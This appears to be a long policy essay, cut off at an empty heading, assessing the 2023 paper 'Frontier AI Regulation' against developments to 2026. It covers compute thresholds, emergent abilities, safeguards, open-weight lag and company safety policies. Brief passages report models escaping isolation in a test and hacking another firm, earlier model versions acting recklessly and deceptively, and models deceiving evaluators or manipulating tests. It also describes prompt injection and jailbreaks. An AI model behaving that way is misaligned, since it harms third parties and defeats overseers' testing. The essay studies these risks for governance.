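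A mathematical result from 2026 illustrates how much models can now do after training. Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, report that about 10,000 coordinated OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. The agents worked for 88 hours and produced some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). None of that work counts as training compute, and counting it would add little toward the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If we assume a model with a trillion active parameters, it would perform about 2 × 10^12 operations for each token it writes. Producing all the tokens would then take 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a quarter of 1% of the threshold, excluding the compute needed to process the text that the agents read.

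Large training runs still matter. Ravindran and colleagues argue for smaller models, but they conclude from recent research that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model acquired in pre-training, and that the expensive work remains concentrated in a few large models from which smaller ones learn. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP can therefore still help a regulator find the companies that do this work, but it is a bad guide to which models in circulation are dangerous. Heim and Koessler expected compute to lose its value as a proxy gradually, which seems about right, although the decline began sooner than they assumed in their advice on pre-training.

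*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared at the governor's request, described thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. It advised letting policymakers replace the metric as well as update the threshold. The 2023 appendix had allowed for the threshold to fall, but a lower threshold would not capture computation done after training.

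### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that make the most advanced models instead of trying to identify dangerous models in advance. In their sample statutory text, the rules cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They estimate that five to ten companies work at the frontier in the United States.

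Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drugmakers. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous. Many banking rules depend on a bank's size and other characteristics, because a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. Similarly, an AI company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a rule about the properties of models would not address either problem. It also might not cover dozens of small models working together, each below the threshold.

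"Frontier AI Regulation" also explains why a law should not simply apply to models with dangerous capabilities. Such a rule would give companies a reason not to look for those capabilities. That would be a serious problem because governments rely heavily on the companies for information about what their models can do. A spending threshold avoids this problem because a company has the same duties regardless of what it finds when it tests its models.

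Ball and Ramakrishnan see it as an advantage that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups, and for most start-ups it is. The weakness of the proposal is that it would also exempt a company that spent $50 million and found a much more efficient way to train models, however dangerous those models were. The 73-fold fall in cost calculated above shows how this could happen. The proposal's definition of the relevant research also depends on its "express or foreseeable aim", which lawyers could dispute as readily as engineers dispute how to count FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the company threshold to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, which is plausible because the list of the biggest spenders changes more slowly than training methods do.

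The proposal is closer to "Frontier AI Regulation" than it first appears. One attraction of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in 2023 was that only rich companies could afford that much compute, so it was already partly a test of wealth. The 2023 standards also included duties on the whole company, such as internal audit and strong security. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep some requirements for particular models in a law that applied to companies. A legislature could also combine the two tests, using a compute threshold to cover a large training run by a company that spends too little to qualify.

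### The word "frontier"

The phrase "frontier" AI models is older than the paper, although Anderljung and Korinek wrote on the website Lawfare in January 2024 that the paper had introduced it. Shevlane and colleagues had defined frontier models two months before the paper came out, and "frontier AI" was in use years earlier. Brigitte Nerlich traced its history in *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post for Making Science Public, after the researcher Jack Stilgoe claimed that OpenAI had coined it. In a news database, Nerlich found the phrase from about 2018, often in Chinese sources. In March 2018 China Daily reported that a minister wanted to train people to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article in the search, from 2019, was by Chinese authors writing about medicine. In these uses "frontier" meant little more than "advanced".

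Anderljung and Korinek's claim is easier to support if they meant the definition. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, replied to Stilgoe that the first proper definition he could find was in the July 2023 paper, most of whose authors did not work for OpenAI. Nerlich noticed that the paper had linked "frontier" to danger, although the word had usually suggested discovery and opportunity.

That meaning soon changed. On 26 July 2023, less than three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, with no mention of danger. The safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul also relied on a comparison with the most advanced models. In November 2026 Ravindran and colleagues still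 found no agreed definition, and listed ones based on relative capability, on capability plus danger, and on training compute.

Other critics rejected the word "frontier" itself. In *The harms of terminology*, published in *AI and Ethics*, Helfrich (2024) argued that people should reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Ravindran and colleagues summarise a common objection, that the term is hype which draws attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms that AI is already causing. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) objected to the metaphor, arguing that the idea of a frontier had given people permission for land grabs and exploitation in American history and could do the same for AI companies.

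The metaphor is an odd fit for the paper, which used "frontier" to argue for restrictions, and the objection applies more strongly to companies that use the word for their own products. The complaint about attention is harder to answer, because a definition limited to severe and mostly future harms does steer regulators towards those harms. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on an effective altruism forum, defended the word when discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but cautioned that AI governance should cover more than those models.

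## Why did the authors think these models needed rules of their own?

In 2023 most existing and proposed AI rules applied to particular settings, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues thought such rules were valuable, but expected them to miss some of the most serious risks from frontier models for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone predicting or noticing them (the Unexpected Capabilities Problem). Developers struggle to prevent people from doing harm with a model after its release (the Deployment Safety Problem). Models, or copies of their abilities, can also spread quickly to people regulators can't reach (the Proliferation Problem).

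Each of these claims rules out an easier solution. If developers could foresee dangerous abilities, governments could wait for a warning before writing a narrow rule. If safeguards worked, a company could sell a dangerous model with its dangerous abilities blocked. If models stayed under their developers' control, a company could withdraw one that turned out badly. If all three claims are true, a regulator who supervises hospitals or power stations is supervising the wrong people, because someone who uses a chatbot to attack a power station does not run it and won't follow the rules for those who do. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to reach developers while they were building a model, when they released it, and afterwards.

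### Abilities that nobody predicted

Developers can forecast a model's loss fairly well. Loss measures the errors a model makes on its training task, usually predicting the next word of a text, and it falls smoothly as developers add compute, parameters and data. Individual skills improve less smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. "Frontier AI Regulation" reprinted a chart from that study showing jumps in skills including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi.

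"Frontier AI Regulation" also pointed out that models improve after release. Customers fine-tune a model on their own data, connect it to a calculator or a search engine, or build it into a larger program. Even simply adding "Let's think step by step" to a question made models better at solving problems. Users also discovered new faults. The nonsense string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, but nobody documented this until years after the model's release. Models had so many possible uses that no developer could test for everything.

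### Are the jumps real?

Two months before the paper came out, three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps were an artefact of how people mark the tests. To show how this could happen, they considered a model that must produce a five-digit answer and scores a point only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5.

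| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

As the model improves, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, but the chance of a perfect answer stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that digits aren't independent, but the approximation matched the published jumps.

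They then tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted errors instead of perfect answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. With a bigger set of test questions, even the small models scored above chance on perfect answers. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing. The researchers even produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI covered the work under a heading that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable".

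Anderljung and colleagues replied in an appendix that this did not fully disprove emergence. They argued that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. They also doubted that a forecaster would know in advance which smooth measure to track. One wrong answer might be numerically close to the right one, while another is far off because of a single slip, such as multiplying instead of dividing. It isn't obvious which should count as more nearly right, and the forecast depends on that choice.

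The reply is strong, and the Stanford arithmetic supports it. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and failing at any step ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes about 4% of its attempts. At 99%, it completes about 74%. Gradual progress on the steps can therefore produce a sudden change in the danger. But if the critics are right, someone who measures progress on the steps can predict that change, which makes testing the parts of a dangerous task more useful than testing only the whole.

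Later research has found jumps that better metrics do not remove. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models on two multiple-choice exams using three metrics, two of them continuous. On all three, performance rose sharply only once the model's loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition with different random seeds. Their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous metric, so which models acquired the skill depended partly on chance. A survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concluded that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

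For a regulator, whether anyone can predict an ability matters more than whether it arrives suddenly. The evidence on predictability favours Anderljung and colleagues. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and fell, jumped, fluctuated, or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also make a clean trend erratic. But Lourie, Hu and Cho used data from only two research projects, and they thought better methods might eventually make forecasts more reliable.

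*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) drew on research showing that models trained on the same data to the same loss end up with the same abilities, even if nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand. A regulator could therefore learn something about one such model by testing another. But developers change their data from one model to the next, so the comparison will often fail.

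The claim that models improve after their initial training has needed little defence. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which later training brought out latent abilities, leaving large differences between models trained with similar amounts of compute. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with a headline about its "emergent cyber capabilities". According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai built the model on the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and attributed every gain to post-training. Z.ai had already published GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, so anyone with enough money and skill could have tried to improve it in a similar way.

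The most striking unplanned ability since 2023 is the cybersecurity skill of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for them. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked the claim against about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in developing exploits, which take advantage of known flaws in software.

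Mythos Preview's cyber ability may not have been a complete surprise, even though nobody trained for it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a step up, but noted that models' cyber performance had already been improving rapidly. Anthropic discovered the ability in its own tests before any general release, so testing worked as Anderljung and colleagues had hoped, but it worked less well for the model's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points to Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but long tasks on a live network were hard to reproduce in a test.

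### Whether safeguards hold

Anderljung and colleagues described specifying exactly what a deep-learning model should do, and making sure that it does it, as a largely unsolved technical problem. Developers trained models to refuse harmful requests, but users kept finding jailbreaks, prompts that got round the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient might contain instructions for the AI assistant managing the inbox to send out private data.

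Misuse would be hard to prevent even if a model were perfectly obedient, because the same ability serves good and bad purposes. A company might use a model to write internal announcements, while a propagandist might use it to write disinformation. The developer often can't tell these uses apart, and almost any restriction that stops the propagandist will also hinder some honest users.

If harm depends on a context that the developer can't see, that is also a reason to regulate users, as Christina Montgomery of IBM had urged at the Senate hearing. Anderljung and colleagues answered that the users who worried them most, such as criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, are also the hardest to regulate. That answer is persuasive for deliberate attacks but weaker for accidents in hospitals or banks, where the user is a known institution with its own regulator.

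Safeguards have improved since 2023, but unevenly. AISI said in its first public report on frontier AI trends, in December 2025, that it had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. However, Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Developers had focused much of their work on safeguards on preventing biological misuse, and BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* notes that AISI found more weaknesses in less heavily defended areas.

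By July 2026 the best safeguards were much stronger than the worst. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to make each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that these costs differed by more than a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be broken for far less. A government or a well-funded criminal group could spend much more than $14,000, so the result doesn't show that any model is secure against them.

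These findings weaken the claim that safeguards can't hold, at least against attackers with modest budgets. They also strengthen the case for common standards. Attackers can choose which model to use, so one company's safeguards protect the public only until a similarly capable rival sells a model with weaker ones. The same problem arises between countries. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison, and that they allowed help with developing cyber exploits.

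### How abilities spread

Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. Anderljung and colleagues described three ways people might get access to such a model. A developer might publish the weights, someone might steal them, or another group might reproduce the model's abilities.

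| Original | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | NVIDIA published the model in February 2019, and investigators found fake social media accounts using its pictures later that year | Immediate |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and users posted them on public websites | About a week |
| ChatGPT | Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model, for less than $600 | About three months |
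| GPT-3 | DeepMind developed Gopher, which beat it on many tests | About seven months |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Outside researchers built and published OpenFold, which was similarly capable | About two years |

The table mixes different kinds of events. The LLaMA leak is the clearest warning, because Meta tried to restrict access to the model but lost control of it within days. Gopher is much weaker evidence of danger to the public, because DeepMind had the money and expertise of a leading laboratory and didn't announce the model until December 2021, a year after developing it. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT, and depended on both Meta's model and OpenAI's outputs. Anderljung and colleagues warned that their examples weren't necessarily typical and that some were beneficial. None of the examples was a theft by an outside intruder. "Frontier AI Regulation"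 based its concern about theft on the long record of criminals and states stealing other valuable digital assets, and noted that a thief could take a model before its developer released it.

Anderljung and colleagues also wrote that other groups commonly reproduced or surpassed new results within one or two years, even when the developer sold only online access. Open-weight models now catch up much faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI used an index that combines many benchmarks to measure how far the best open-weight model on each day since January trailed the best models of any kind. The average lag was four months if the open-weight model only had to come within the margin of error of the older model's score, and six if it had to score strictly higher. Epoch had estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so the paper's figure was probably too high even when it was published.

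The latest figure is similar. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

The true gap is probably somewhat wider. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests, and that the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a separate comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

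Open-weight models' lag behind closed ones currently matters most for cyberattacks, where estimates of the lag are close together. In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. In October, Epoch AI published a similar estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3's score matched that of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

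A lag of that length gives defenders some time, but not much. If an ability first appears in a closed model in April, people can, on average, download something comparable by about November. Rivals could take longer to match an unusually large advance. But withholding a dangerous model mostly gives people time to repair the software it could be used to attack. Whether governments should also restrict the release of open weights is a separate and more bitterly disputed question.

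### Has any model become dangerous enough?

None of this would justify special rules if frontier models stayed harmless. The paper's judgement that no deployed model was yet dangerous enough to justify them is out of date, or very nearly so, at least for cyberattack.

In early 2024, according to AISI, the best models could barely complete cyber tasks meant for beginners. In its 2026 tests, Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers directed it to and gave it access. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, which uses the same abilities to help secure critical software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, described the model's skill with exploits as a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for the cautious release.

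OpenAI and the developer of Mythos Preview made opposite decisions about general release within three weeks. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale through its online service on 23 April. Both models worried the government testers at AISI, who said the models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing and had prompted international warnings.

"Frontier AI Regulation" gave the example of "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm". Mythos Preview has unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities, but it is less certain that they could cause catastrophic harm, because AISI tested the model on vulnerable networks in a controlled setting. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. Many organisations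 do not have hardened networks.

In biology the evidence is more indirect. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could be up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found models improving rapidly in every area it tested, with performance in some doubling every eight months. Help with troubleshooting could make laboratory work easier for a malicious amateur as well as speed up honest research. But troubleshooting is only one part of that work, and the result does not show that a non-expert could use a model to design and make a biological weapon, which was the paper's example.

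Evidence that a model might evade human control is weaker still. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals", even though its staff used the model heavily for coding and other work. The Institute for Security and Technology gave a less reassuring account. It reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved, but that the company would not say reckless and deceptive behaviour had disappeared entirely.

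## What would developers have had to do?

The four standards in "Frontier AI Regulation" cover risk assessment, outside scrutiny, the terms of release and monitoring after release. Anderljung and colleagues thought the standards suited other foundation models too, because hardly any standards specific to frontier models existed yet. They expected more to be developed, and sketched some stricter practices for the most advanced models.

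### Testing for danger and control

The developer would look for dangerous capabilities during training and immediately after it. Training a frontier model can take several months, and developers usually save copies of the model along the way. If a copy shows a dangerous capability, the developer can act before the capability grows or the model leaks.

In 2023 such a test usually meant defining a behaviour the model should not show, such as designing a biochemical weapon or persuading someone to commit a crime, and then having skilled people try to bring it out. The result depended heavily on who was trying. Anderljung and colleagues wanted tests that were cheaper, more standardised, less dependent on the tester's judgement, and safe to run. Safety became a practical problem. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models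 escaped their isolation and compromised another company's systems.

The developer would also assess controllability, the extent to which a model reliably does what its user or developer intends. Some of this is fairly easy to check, such as whether the model invents facts, refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks. Checking whether a model can deceive its evaluators about its capabilities is much harder. The paper suggested looking inside the model for the causes of its behaviour. If a model represents what a user believes, and that representation affects what it tells the user is true, it can probably manipulate people through their beliefs. The paper called all this an open area of research, and it still is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) declines to guarantee that the company can always show its models won't commit sabotage, partly because models may increasingly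 be able to detect and manipulate tests.

### Dangerous compared with what?

Under the paper's counterfactual test, a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without the model. If 2 in 100 amateurs who try to make a toxin succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and 3 in 100 succeed with the model's help, only the one extra success is attributed to the model. OpenAI had assessed GPT-4 in this way.

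It is hard to decide what "without it" should include. If it includes every rival model already on sale, danger can build up without any single model failing the test. Ten successive models could each add one success in 100, which a regulator might consider tolerable, and together raise the amateurs' success rate from 2 in 100 to 12 in 100. Anthropic's threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons avoids this by using a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model meets the threshold if it can replace a rare specialist whom a team would otherwise have to recruit in that world. I think a fixed baseline tracks the total danger better, but a developer may have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

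Risk assessments would also account for society's defences. If every DNA synthesis company screened its orders, the same biological knowledge would be less dangerous, and a regulator could relax the rules on an unchanged model. Anderljung and colleagues hoped that developers would use safe frontier models to strengthen those defences. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, is close to what they hoped for.

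### What outsiders would need

"Frontier AI Regulation" called for independent auditors and red teams, including experts from government, because internal testers work for a company that wants to release its model. The outside testers would need experience in drawing out the abilities of new models, which the paper called something of an art. They would also need access to the whole system that customers would use, enough money and time, and a way to check updates quickly. Their results would go to the public or a regulator, with some protection for trade secrets and dangerous details. The paper warned that an audit without enough time and resources could do harm by giving false assurance.

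### The four levels of risk

The test results would then determine how the developer could release the model. The paper illustrated its four risk levels with AI assistants that were increasingly capable in biology.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
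| No severe risk found, but significant uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person, but has no new insights | Release it, monitor it carefully and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity | Release it with strong safeguards, or only for beneficial uses |
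| Severe risk | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Don't release it, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

If one company built all four in turn, the chatbot would pass easily, even if users found ways to improve it, because it offers less information than a school textbook. The literature assistant would also do nothing alarming in tests, but someone might later fine-tune it or connect it to other tools. The company would therefore watch for such improvements, and after perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move down to the lowest level.

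The vaccine assistant is a harder case, because the knowledge that helps a vaccine laboratory could also help an attacker. The company might check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning, prohibit some uses and monitor the rest, and it would have to test whether these safeguards worked. The last assistant removes the need for a skilled human accomplice. The company could not release it, and might need a regulator's approval even to keep experimenting with it.

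The 12-month watch now looks too slow. By 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to six months on public tests, so people could often download a comparable model before the 12 months were over.

A more basic problem is the boundary between the two highest levels. The table's examples differ in what the assistant can do, but the paper's text bans release only if the developer can't reduce the risk with sufficiently high confidence. The pandemic assistant could therefore move down a level if its safeguards were good enough, and someone has to decide whether they are. OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit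 them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it chose, perhaps rightly, to strengthen the safeguards for release, which corresponds to the paper's third level rather than its fourth.

### Testing again after release

Because models can improve after release, the paper suggested a lightweight reassessment about every three months and another before any large update. Developers would also collect incident reports, tighten the safeguards if a model moved up a level, and keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw the model at short notice.

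Anthropic's policy originally set a similar timetable, with evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had reason to worry about quality, since some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. But users constantly find new ways to improve a model's performance, and six months is a long time between evaluations, so the paper's idea of a quick check between full assessments still seems sensible.

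### Stricter practices for later models

Anderljung and colleagues expected future frontier models to need more than these four standards. They proposed that developers avoid large jumps in capability, and suggested measuring jumps by compute. If the largest model known to be safe used 10^25 FLOP and the standard allowed a fourfold increase, the next model could use up to 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms had become twice as efficient in the meantime, the limit would fall to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

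Before training a model, developers would use small versions of it to predict what the full one could do, and would change their plans if they predicted dangerous capabilities. They would adopt state-of-the-art security and the best available alignment techniques, particularly to guard against models that understand their own situation and deceive people. An internal audit team would check how well the company managed its risks.

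Forecasting has proved the hardest of these to put into practice. Anthropic's earlier policy called for tests with a safety margin, so that they would give warning before a model with six times the scale became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, and judged the risk minimal at the time.

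### How much the survey proves

"Frontier AI Regulation" supported its standards with the survey of 51 experts described earlier. Fifty of them (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, and nobody disagreed. The paper also cited 94% support for risk assessments before training and 93% for pausing development if a model showed sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

These figures show that the people working on AI safety and governance largely agreed, but they are much weaker evidence about experts in general. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their list of 92 invitees was probably biased towards people they knew, and that it lacked specialists from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety, who have long experience of regulating dangerous technology. The 50 supporters were 54% of those invited. The views of the 41 people who did not respond are unknown, though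 surely not all of them objected.

The survey, which the paper cited as expert support for its standards, was also not independent of the paper. Of the 33 respondents who allowed the researchers to publish their names, seven were among the paper's authors and another seven appear in its acknowledgements.

The statements were also easy to agree with. On risk assessment, respondents rated only whether companies should take "extensive measures" to identify and evaluate risks. The statement left out who would judge the result and what would happen if it was bad. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes, or about 13 seconds a statement if they answered all 50. Schuett and colleagues suspected that more specific wording would have reduced agreement, but saw the broad support as a foundation for later work.

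Overall, company employees supported the safety practices more strongly than other respondents did, but they were less supportive of some of the more demanding ones. On the scale from −2 to 2, they averaged 1.4 for pausing after a dangerous result, against 1.9 for everyone else, and 0.5 for notifying a government before release, against 1.5 for academics. With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only a hint that companies are less keen on safety practices that require them to give up control.

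### Principles or rules

Agreement on general duties did not settle how precisely a law should describe them. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) took up that question. Two of its five authors had signed the 2023 paper. A principle might require that frontier systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce, and companies can more easily tell whether they comply. But rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter's example is Volkswagen, which gamed the rules on diesel emissions. Principles last longer and leave room for better methods.

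The chapter recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and independent parties supervise companies closely, and urgently building regulators' expertise. The law could become more specific as good practice emerged. The right level of detail would vary by duty. Reporting requirements could be quite specific because regulators already knew what information they wanted from developers. Tests for dangerous capabilities should remain loosely defined, even in voluntary standards, because the methods were changing quickly and a model's developer usually knew best how to draw out its abilities. Security requirements could fall somewhere in between.

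Schuett and colleagues assumed that a regulator can judge a company's safety argument more easily than it can write detailed rules. That is plausible, just as an examiner can mark an answer without first listing everything a good one must contain. But they also assumed that regulators had limited expertise and that companies' interests differed from the public's. A vague principle then lets the company propose first what counts as acceptable risk, and the regulator may not know enough to object. They acknowledged this tension in their chapter and said it was unclear whether misaligned incentives favoured principles or rules. The approach therefore depends on governments hiring capable people quickly.

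American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules towards principles. The shift began in the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. But nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, started out knowing more than the industry, because the military had developed the technology.

The four risk levels combine both approaches. A rule ties each level to particular terms of release, but words such as "severe" and "sufficiently high confidence" leave most of the difficult judgement to whoever applies it.

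### What companies do in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now do some version of all four things the paper recommended: they test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outsiders, match safeguards to the results and update their assessments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the closest to the paper's scheme. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

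In this respect company practice has moved beyond the paper's four basic standards, which concentrated on release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containing models in isolated environments during research and closely monitoring them when staff use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument backed by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, however, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, only sometimes covers models used internally.

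Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its policy now calls for developers to make a "strong argument" that they have kept a given danger under control, and leaves open how they do so. This is much like the principles that Schuett and colleagues recommended, and Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like. Its experience with testing helps to explain the change. In the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (the reports that accompany a model's release), Anthropic noted that it was becoming harder to rule out a dangerous level of skill at AI research. Doing so took more subjective judgement than the company liked. "Frontier AI Regulation" had expressed the hope that tests would become more objective as the field matured, but in this area they became less so.

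Anthropic also withdrew its firmest promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In the February 2026 version, it separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

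The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, defended it, arguing in part that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work. Both points can be true. Anthropic's argument about competition is reasonable, but it made the change before the situation it feared had arisen. This is good evidence for the 2023 paper's view that self-regulation would not be enough, since a company can rewrite a voluntary standard when it expects the standard to become burdensome.

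### What outside evaluators still lack

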